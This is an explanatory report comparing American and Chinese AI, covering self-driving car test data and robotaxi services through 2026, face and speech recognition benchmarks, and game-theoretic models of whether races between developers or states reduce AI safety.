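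The two-year forecast was too optimistic. Stanford HAI's comparison shows that the US still had a substantial lead in language models in 2023, and China has not taken the lead on Epoch AI's index since. The longer forecast runs until 2028 and could still come true, but China has mostly followed so far, and because it is months behind, it would have to develop faster than the US to overtake it.

Lee was mainly interested in business, where the results are more mixed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, at least seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese. But closed models, most of them American, accounted for 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. In self-driving taxis, Baidu's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, or about 210,000 a week. Its American rival Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week that year.

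Lee's reasoning about data has held up less well than his forecasts. Qian points out that Chinese and American developers train their language models on largely the same internet text. Only about 1.1% of that text is in Chinese. Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps such as WeChat, which outside programs can't search, and Chinese companies have little reason to share that text with each other.

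Developers also now put much more effort into post-training, which improves a model's skills after it has learned from general text. Qian cites an estimate that puts post-training at 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. This stage needs specialised material, such as difficult problems with reliable answers, and large collections of consumer data, such as shopping records, can't replace it. Chinese laboratories still buy some of this material.

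Lee later made a narrower claim in a talk from Beijing reported by VentureBeat. He said China would come to dominate consumer AI and robot manufacturing, while the United States would keep its lead in business AI and advanced research.

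## Road tests and product tests: self-driving cars, face recognition and speech

In 2018 people could compare particular Chinese and American AI products, but nobody could give the two countries' AI systems the same general test. The fullest record was for self-driving cars, because California required companies that tested on its public roads to file a yearly report. Some Chinese companies tested there too, so companies from both countries filed the same kind of report.

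The form counted disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the automated system. According to the California DMV (2019), the state's motor vehicle department, 48 companies filed reports for the year to November 2018. Their cars had driven about 2.05 million miles in autonomous mode, roughly four times as far as the year before. The Robot Report, a trade publication, put the filings in a table, from which these are the main American and Chinese entries:

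| Company | Miles driven, 2018 | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) | 1,271,587 | 0.09 | 11,017 | 5,596 |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 447,621 | 0.19 | 5,205 | 1,254 |
| Pony.ai | 16,356 | 0.98 | 1,022 | |
| Baidu | 18,093 | 4.86 | 206 | 41 |

On these figures, Baidu's drivers took over more than 50 times as often per mile as Waymo's. Pony.ai did much better than Baidu and about as well as the American company Nuro. Pony.ai is hard to assign to one country because two former Baidu engineers founded it in California.

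### Why disengagement rates mislead

The California DMV warned that it did not intend the reports for comparing companies. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) called them a poor way to judge how well the technology worked.

The biggest problem is that each company decided which takeovers counted as disengagements. A disengagement could occur when the technology failed or when the safety driver needed to take control. AECCafe's *State reports show that robot cars aren’t ready for public roads* gives Uber's total as 70,165 interventions in 26,899 miles, or 2.6 per mile, nearly 29,000 times Waymo's rate. Uber's cars may well have been worse, but most of a difference that large almost certainly came from Uber reporting takeovers that Waymo left out.

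Waymo's total number of disengagements is uncertain. Techwire reports that Waymo's testers intervened 114 times, whereas AECCafe says that a test driver took control 76 times, or once every 16,447 miles. The smaller number may leave out disengagements initiated by the car.

Companies also chose their routes. Cruise tested in San Francisco, where a mile of crowded streets is harder to drive than a mile of wide suburban road. A company could improve its rate by repeating easy routes. Looking for situations that its cars could not yet handle was more useful testing, but could make the rate worse.

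Pony.ai's rate was also based on only 16 disengagements in 16,356 miles. If disengagements happen at random at a steady rate, that count is consistent with a true rate between about 0.6 and 1.6 per 1,000 miles. Baidu had 88 disengagements, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies, though differences in their routes or in how they defined a disengagement could.

A low disengagement rate isn't necessarily a good sign for safety either. Jim McPherson, a lawyer quoted by Techwire, pointed out that an automated system's failure to disengage can also be an error. A cautious safety driver who takes over early makes the test safer but raises the reported rate. If companies competed on the rate, they would have a reason to tell their drivers to wait longer, which would reduce the safety margin.

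The mileage is better evidence, because a company can't drive 1.27 million miles without many cars and drivers. Waymo and Cruise together drove 84% of the autonomous miles in California, while Baidu and Pony.ai drove less than 2%.

### Beijing's own figures

Baidu did most of its reported driving in China rather than California. Beijing gave the company its first licence plates for public road tests on 22 March 2018. According to Xinhua (2018), the city opened 33 roads with a total length of 105 kilometres on the outskirts, away from densely populated areas. Before using these roads, a car had to complete 5,000 kilometres on closed test fields and pass an assessment.

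Eight companies drove 153,565 kilometres (95,421 miles) on Beijing's roads in 2018. Baidu drove 91% of that distance and held 45 of the 56 test plates (Baidu, 2019). Pony.ai drove about 10,000 kilometres, and the ride-hailing company Didi drove 78 (TechNode, 2019).

Baidu drove nearly five times as far in Beijing as in California. But Waymo drove 13 times as far in California as all eight companies combined did in Beijing. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap between the countries, because testing in Beijing only began in March and other Chinese cities had their own programmes. The Beijing miles were also rather repetitive. If testing had stayed on the city's original 105 kilometres of road, the cars would have covered each stretch more than 1,400 times.

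Baidu presented the report as recognition of its "technological leadership", but distance driven alone cannot establish that. The South China Morning Post's website noted that the report did not show how safe the cars were. California's disengagement counts had serious faults, but they did record some of the failures.

### Who could test, and who could carry passengers

The two countries regulated these tests differently. The United States had no national testing permit, and each state set its own rules. By February 2019 California had given 62 companies permission to test with a safety driver, but only Waymo had permission to test without one. Arizona required much less of companies than California did.

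China issued national rules in April 2018, and they took effect on 1 May. Covington (2018), an American law firm, and Conventus Law's *A Brief Comment On Administrative Rules On The Administration Of Road Testing* (2018) describe the main requirements:

- The applicant had to be a company registered in China, with accident cover of at least 5 million yuan (about $800,000) for each car.
- The car had to pass tests on a closed site, including checks by an outside body, before going onto public roads.
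- A driver with at least three years' experience had to stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over.
- The car had to record at least the 90 seconds before any accident, and the company had to keep the data for three years.
- The car could drive itself only on designated roads, generally for no more than 18 months, and could not carry anyone unconnected with the test.

Officials could withdraw permission after a serious traffic violation or accident, or if they thought the tests carried major safety risks.

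Local officials reviewed applications under these rules, and Covington noted that the rules gave them no objective criteria, which left them a great deal of discretion. A company in China needed permission city by city, much as an American company needed it state by state, but China, unlike the United States, set a national minimum.

That minimum makes it harder to argue that China was simply willing to take more risks than the United States. China's written rules for testing self-driving cars were stricter than Arizona's, though local officials may not have applied them strictly.

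The rules also affected which country could offer a working service first. Waymo launched Waymo One, a commercial ride service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, on 5 December 2018 (Waymo, 2018). China's national testing rules banned unrelated passengers, which would have made a similar service very difficult to run there. Part of the American lead in public use may therefore have come from the law rather than better technology.

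Waymo One started small. KTAR, a Phoenix radio station, reported that Waymo limited the service to about 200 riders, all from its earlier trials, and to an area of roughly 100 square miles. Trained Waymo drivers still sat behind the wheel, although the company had already given some early riders trips with nobody in the driver's seat.

Baidu's plans were not far behind. In April 2019 its chief executive, Robin Li, said it would begin testing a taxi service with up to 100 cars in the city of Changsha later that year, according to Pandaily's *Baidu Takes Massive Lead in Autonomous Driving Compared to Industry Peers*.

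### Face recognition, speech and payments

Chinese companies had a much stronger claim to lead in face recognition, and the evidence came from an ongoing test run by NIST, the US government's standards institute. Developers from any country could submit finished software, which NIST ran on photographs they had not seen. This avoided the main faults of the disengagement reports, because companies could not choose easy cases or count their own errors. In 2018 the Shanghai company Yitu ranked at or near the top, and other Chinese developers, including SenseTime, also did very well.

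One of the two tasks NIST tested was verification, in which the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. The software gives the pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above some threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed true matches. To compare programs fairly, NIST therefore held the rate of false matches fixed and measured how often each program missed a true match.

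In identification, the software searches for one face among many, as when police look for a suspect in a database. NIST's main collection for this task held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. The best software failed in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014.

Most of those photographs were fairly well-controlled portraits, so a high rank did not guarantee good results with a badly lit street camera. NIST also used smaller collections of more difficult images. Entry was voluntary, and Microsoft took part but Google, Facebook and Amazon did not. Despite these limits, the results show that Chinese companies could match or beat the best software submitted, which is stronger evidence of their ability than a funding total. The results are also some evidence that investment in Chinese face recognition had produced capable software.

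The two countries were more evenly matched in speech recognition. A team from iFlytek and the University of Science and Technology of China led the 2018 CHiME challenge, an international contest to transcribe conversations recorded at dinner parties. Microsoft and IBM had come close to human transcribers on recordings of English telephone calls. These tests used different recordings, and a system's results in English are a poor guide to how well it understands Mandarin.

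China was far ahead in the use of mobile payments. This lead didn't reflect greater AI ability, but it gave companies a place to use their AI systems. In 2017, for example, Alipay, the payment service affiliated with Alibaba, let customers at a KFC in Hangzhou pay by showing their faces.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Self-driving taxis now carry enough passengers to allow a comparison of actual services. Waymo is the largest single operator with recent ride figures available. It gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week earlier in 2026, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, and serves 15 American markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

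Baidu's Apollo Go had passed 250,000 rides a week by the end of October 2025, according to Baidu and Uber. Its lead over Chinese rivals and its distance behind Waymo are hard to measure precisely because the companies publish different figures for different dates, but Waymo clearly led in 2025. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports 15 million Waymo trips that year, an average of about 288,000 a week, while Apollo Go had only recently reached just over 250,000 a week by October.

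Waymo appears to have pulled further ahead since then. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to show that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in California between July and September 2026. Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometres worldwide in the same three months, according to Baidu (2026).

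Miles driven make Waymo look slightly better than it is, however, because it drove 47.9% of its California miles without a rider. Its rides in the state fell by 3% from the previous quarter, to 4.08 million, even though it drove 18% more miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to enter new areas.

Hubbard's figures also show why the old disengagement rates need careful interpretation. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. That is over 50 times Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate and almost exactly Baidu's rate that year. In 2018 Waymo was counting the times a driver in the car took over, whereas remote staff now help cars that have no driver, so the higher rate doesn't mean that its cars became 50 times worse.

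Pony.ai drove only 16,356 miles in California in 2018. It had 2,768 vehicles at the end of September 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. It aims to have 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year. Its service area in Guangzhou alone covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?*. In April, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, called Apollo Go China's largest provider, with "hundreds of vehicles". If that was accurate, Pony.ai may since have overtaken Apollo Go in fleet size. WeRide, another Chinese operator that tested in California in 2018, also runs services in China.

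Chinese companies have been quicker to go abroad. Apollo Go runs a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai and is testing in London, and Pony.ai has begun driverless test rides in Zagreb. Waymo has yet to launch its first foreign services, planned for London and Tokyo. Baidu says Apollo Go's "global footprint" is 30 cities, but this probably includes cities where it is only testing, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 15.

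Regulators have slowed the companies in both countries. China suspended new permits after more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, which prevented every operator, not just Apollo Go, from adding cars or entering new cities. The authorities had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs. Permits had resumed by July 2026, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). In November California barred Waymo from its freeways after incidents there, and the company paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Unlike the Chinese suspension, California's order applied to only one company.

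Self-driving cars are not yet profitable in either country. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo had an operating loss of $2.05 billion between July and September 2026, on revenue of $372 million. Pony.ai's operating loss was $68.7 million. The Alphabet division's loss in those three months exceeded the $1.15 billion that Pony.ai held in cash and similar assets. The American advantage in funding matters here because Waymo can expand while running losses that Pony.ai could not sustain for long.

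The cautious forecasts of 2018 have proved the most accurate. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, thought it might take decades for self-driving cars to become ubiquitous, and eight years later they still serve only some cities. Cruise, which ranked second to Waymo in the California filings, planned to put its cars into service in 2019 but missed that date, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in 2024.

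The Chinese government expected fully autonomous vehicles to make up 10% of the country's car sales by 2030. People in China buy more than 20 million new cars a year, so 10% would be over 2 million. Pony.ai hopes to have 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Private cars could add to the total, but robotaxis alone will not bring China anywhere near 2 million sales a year by 2030.

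## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Researchers who worried about losing control of AI used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study whether rivalry reduces safety. They modeled competitors who want to win and can gain speed by taking risks, then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Such models are useful for finding out what an argument about racing has to assume, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of a disaster.

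### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provided the formal basis for much of the 2018 argument. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a report, and a journal published it in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

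Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weak team can beat a strong one by taking fewer of them. How much this helps depends on µ. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If µ is 10, skipping precautions makes little difference to who wins.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

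Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ.
- The team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now higher by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

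In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with enmity (e) and the number of teams (n). When µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the fewest precautions. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

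s = Δ/e

This is because the runner-up can win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's level, s, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will not try to overtake the leader as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or equivalently, s is at most Δ/e. If the leader set its safety any higher, the runner-up would cut its own safety to win.

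For two countries and µ = 1, the risks of disaster are:

| What the countries know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

These percentages depend on the choice of µ and on the assumption that a developer that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. With µ = 2 and enmity 1, for example, the three risks are 0%, 33% and 42%.

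Surprisingly, the countries are safest when neither knows its own capability or its rival's. A country without this information has to choose one level of precaution for every position it might be in, while a country that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a specific reason to cut corners. But more information does not always increase the risk. In the table, at enmity 0.5, two countries that know both capabilities are safer than two that each know only their own.

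Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability by pointing out that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. The assumption was reasonable in 2013 but is less so in late 2026, when anyone can look up how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. Still, nobody knows how far either country is from a system that would decide the race.

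### Does a lead buy safety?

A common American argument is that the United States should build a large lead over China so that it can be careful. The formula s = Δ/e makes this argument precise, and in the model the argument holds. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 20%, and a lead of 0.6 allows 60%.

But the formula also includes enmity. Suppose the United States doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but the measures it takes to do so raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. The safety level stays at 40%. The more a country dreads its rival winning, the stronger its motive to seek a lead and the less safety it gets from a lead of any given size.

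The model also assigns capability at random before the race begins, and teams cannot increase it. It therefore describes what a country can do with a lead it already has, but not the effects of trying to gain one. A rival might notice the attempt and speed up. Both countries would then reach dangerous systems sooner, possibly with the same gap between them as before.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled an international race that develops over time. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) summarises their finding that a larger gap between the competitors lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A likely reason is that a hostile competitor who is behind prefers a reckless gamble to certain defeat.

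A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. Estimates for 2026 mostly put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if the leader paused to do safety work, the follower would take longer than that to catch up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it slows down as it gets closer. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader needs 12 months to catch up.

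The time a follower needs to reach the leader shrinks if chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause both countries have agreed to. A follower that secretly broke the agreement after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The agreement in the example stops being worthwhile when that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 32, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. At the outset, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would need 4.4 months instead of 12.

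All these numbers come from an assumed scenario, so they are much less reliable than they look. The direction of the effects is easier to believe. A lead gives the leader a limited amount of time, and less when the follower has plenty of its own chips.

### Luck, and harm from the loser

In the 2013 model, the competitor with the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery and colleagues thought this was extreme, since progress in AI depends on many decisions whose results nobody can predict. In their model, two competitors choose their safety levels, and a higher score only makes winning more likely. The race's decisiveness is how much a higher score raises the chance of winning, and the 2013 model is the limiting case in which decisiveness is infinite.

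In the model, more decisive races are more dangerous for most parameter values. This makes sense because competitors have more to gain from cutting corners when a small increase in speed decides the race.

They also found that the warning about public information holds only when decisiveness is high. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, or feel less pressure to do so if they find they are far apart. When luck matters a good deal, the second effect is larger, and the race is safer if capabilities are public than if each side knows only its own.

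Emery and colleagues use the American atomic bomb project to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay for more calculations. They think the government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

Their other change was to let the loser cause a disaster too. In the 2013 model only the winner's precautions matter, but a country that comes second in AI still has powerful AI. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because losers tend to be weak competitors who have taken the fewest precautions, and because each side has a reason to leave the work of safety to the other. The United States and China would presumably both keep their systems after either had "won", so this version seems closer to their situation.

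### Races in many rounds, and races among many firms

Han and colleagues modelled a race as a series of rounds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates their model, in which many developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. Developers earn a little from the market in every round, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. In any round, customers may also find out that a developer skipped precautions and refuse its product.

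When the final prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on two numbers: the probability that carelessness ends in disaster, and v, the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one. Two careless developers are better off than two careful ones if the risk is below 1 − 1/v, because they finish sooner. But carelessness spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3v), because a careless developer who competes with a careful one takes the whole prize. If v is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers become careless even though they would all be better off careful, and a regulator could help them by enforcing precautions.

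In a long race, where income along the way matters more than a distant prize, developers can be too cautious. For example, two developers might share a market worth 4 per round, where precautions cost each of them 1 and customers catch a careless developer half the time. Each earns 1 per round if both are careful and an average of 1.5 if both are careless, before accounting for the risk of disaster. If that risk is below one third, both would do better by being careless, but fear of being caught keeps them careful. Stricter rules would then only slow down useful work.

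Both results are based only on the developers' own gains and losses. In the model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's earnings but harms no one else, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable. The model therefore suits accident risk better than loss of control.

Cimpeanu and colleagues varied how the developers are connected. When a few developers compete with and influence many others, carelessness becomes much less common, and a regulator might need to supervise only those few. When all the developers have similar numbers of connections, the results hardly change. These findings are more relevant to an industry than to a race between two governments.

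*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety, so the winner's AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be worse off once one succeeds, because a firm that dropped out would suffer the same catastrophe without any chance of the prize.

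Giving the firms more resources always brings the result sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. When there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that limits on computing power don't always help, and that a firm which credibly commits to going slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. American controls on chip exports differ because they reduce only one side's resources.

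### When competitors can watch each other stop

Teams in the 2013 model make one choice and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead asked when two competitors would stop, because company leaders had said they would slow down if their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but thought the model might also apply to the United States and China.

Both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and they can't restart. A firm's profits grow as its own technology improves and shrink as its rival's does. While the leading firm is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk per unit of time is the hazard rate, λ, which either stays constant or rises as the technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they continue to profit from the technology they have built.

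Going a little further would raise a firm's profits at some proportional rate if its rival stayed where it was, but it would also expose everything the firm has to the hazard rate. Each firm compares these two rates, and the stopping threshold is the first point at which, with the two firms level, the hazard rate is at least as high as the rate of profit growth.

Rivalry can raise this threshold. In one example, better technology raises the value of the market at a rate of 0.3 per unit of progress. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3. If customers move towards the better product, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 by pulling ahead, so both may continue until the hazard rate is 0.8. If the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, the firms may therefore continue for 3.5 units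 of progress instead of 1.

Still, neither firm goes past the threshold in any equilibrium, provided that each sees at once when the other stops and both know that they are rational. A firm that stops at the threshold knows that its rival will see this, decide that going on alone isn't worth the danger, and stop too. Competition does make the race longer than a monopolist would choose.

#### Slow detection

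Things get worse if news of a stop arrives late. Until its rival finds out, a firm that has stopped loses ground while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh calculated how fast detection has to be in a simplified case, where the firms have already reached the threshold and the hazard rate is constant. Let a firm's own progress raise its profits at rate α and its rival's progress reduce them at rate β, and let r be the rate at which it discounts the future. If detections arrive at a rate below

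rα/(λ − α + β)

then racing forever is an equilibrium, although the firms may also manage to stop.

They illustrate this with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, which gives a rate of 1/15. If the unit of time is a year, an average delay of up to 15 years would be tolerable. This standard is very easy to meet because the hazard rate of 1 leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a single year of racing, so firms would stop even with little hope that the other will follow.

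When detection is faster than the minimum, every equilibrium eventually ends in a stop. Each firm would rather stop second, so both wait at first, and the expected delay is roughly proportional to the time detection takes.

#### Three zones of trust

The greater difficulty comes when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh define trust as the probability that the rival is rational and would respond. With the same values and an average detection delay of two years, their formulas give these zones:

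| Trust | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 9–17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Endless racing becomes unlikely. At 50% trust, two rational firms have at most a 4% chance of never stopping |

There are two limits because firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on an agreed date, in which case each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Or one can stop first, betting that its rival is rational and will soon learn that it has stopped.

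Faster detection makes it safer for a firm to stop first, but it also reduces the loss from waiting to check whether the other firm has stopped, which undermines an agreement to stop together. At a trust level of about 8%, such an agreement can hold if detection takes three years on average, but not if it takes one year, because both firms would wait for proof. If detection takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the race is likely to end. Some trust is always necessary, however good the monitoring, and in this example the minimum is nearly 5%.

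The low percentages are not reassuring, because they again reflect the extreme hazard rate. With a hazard rate of 0.6 and a two-year delay, the same formulas raise the trust needed to avoid certain disaster from 9% to 38%, so the race is harder to stop when the technology is less dangerous. The example also violates Fudenberg and Koh's condition for this part of the model, that r must be larger than α − β, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

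#### Why transparency hurts in one model and helps in another

The 2013 model and *Racing to Ruin* disagree about transparency mainly because they deal with different information. Armstrong and colleagues considered what teams know about each other's capability before making a single, final choice. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, and because each team chooses only once, it can't respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh considered whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped while there is still time to do the same.

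For the United States and China, publishing how good their best models are is different in practice from letting inspectors check that training has stopped. The case for inspections doesn't depend on settling whether publishing capabilities is wise.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that danger comes only from moving forward. If an advanced system stayed dangerous for as long as it existed, stopping would not remove the risk. Firms would then respond only to how fast the risk was growing, so a high but steady risk would not stop them. Firms already in great danger would even race for longer, because they would have less to lose.

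*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) changed this assumption two months later. In this model, firms choose their speed at every moment and can restart after a pause. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race, or pace themselves by moving only as fast as safety research allows.

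The results again fall into three regions. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and two firms that are level with safety research cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half of top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing slows the firms less when safety research is fast, so a smaller hazard is enough to make it worthwhile.

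This model also covers systems that a developer has built but not released. If rivals see a new system only after a fixed delay, a firm can break an agreement, race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. If firms doing safety research advance at half of top speed, a six-month delay would allow a hidden lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle region, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough, so revealing internal progress makes cooperation easier. The same disclosure could make the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, but here rivals can punish a cheat by racing, and that threat deters cheating.

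### Why competition need not reduce safety

Any theory of racing has to explain why most products are fairly safe even though most industries are competitive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, gives three reasons why companies invest in safety. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them. Courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Regulators set minimum standards, and companies that release unsafe products may prompt stricter ones.

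Drug companies, for example, gain a great deal from being first to market, but they don't generally win by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that law and the market have raised the lowest level of safety at which a company can profitably compete. In the 2013 model's terms, a team can no longer choose a safety level s close to 0.

Being first may also be worth less than the models assume. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, customers and dealings with regulators. If that advantage outweighs the benefits of being first, companies gain little from speed and have no reason to cut corners for it. Askell and colleagues accepted this, and described their work as analyzing pessimistic cases in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

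They nevertheless expected all three incentives to be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex system is, and its developers may not be able to either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A disaster could cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the danger is greatest. National rules may drive companies abroad. And if a sudden advance gave one company an enormous advantage, it might no longer need to worry about customers or courts.

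Companies might then all want more safety than any of them can justify alone. Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make co-operation easier: trust, large shared gains from co-operation, small losses for a company that is careful when others are not, small gains from taking advantage of another company's care, and large shared losses if nobody is careful. Companies that meet a common safety standard can still compete on everything else.

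Much of this reassurance does not apply to governments, which have no customers to lose and no regulator above them. The conditions for co-operation are the same, though, and in a recent model of two states the outcome depends on the last of them.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state might stop racing out of pure self-interest. In the 2013 model a disaster is never worse than seeing the most hated rival succeed. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which makes it faster but adds a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They call the cost of a catastrophe C, measured against the value of a safe win. A state's choice also depends on W, the winner's advantage, and on σ, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give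 the following limits:

| W | σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. People who think loss of control could mean human extinction will probably put C well above 8.9, but those who think of it as an expensive accident will not.

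When the states are unequal, the leader is more willing to pause than it would be in an even contest, since it expects to win anyway, and the laggard is less willing. With the values in the top row, the cost needed to make a laggard join a pause rises from 1.6 towards 4.2 as the gap widens. A large lead may therefore make an agreement harder to reach, which is another reason to doubt that a lead simply improves safety.

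The model understates how much states would lose by pausing. When both states pause, one of them still builds the AI, with complete safety and without delay, so the model's "moratorium" amounts to careful development. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether such AI is possible, but in their formulas one state always succeeds, and σ affects only which one. They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and cite open letters, American opinion polls and international summits since 2023. Most of this evidence concerns Western opinion, and it does not show what value of C the Chinese leadership would accept.

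Tan's *The Suicide Region* also models the United States and China but reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, a catastrophe would strike both countries, whichever of them caused it. Each country therefore expects the same harm whether it deploys early or waits, so the harm doesn't affect its decision, and both deploy early despite the danger. The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is about how much one country's restraint reduces the danger. American restraint would achieve very little, however terrible the catastrophe, if China would soon build the same unsafe system that the United States had declined to build. But if a careful country has a good chance of finishing first, or of persuading its rival to wait, the size of the catastrophe becomes the strongest reason to hold back.

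## Experiments and simulation games with human players

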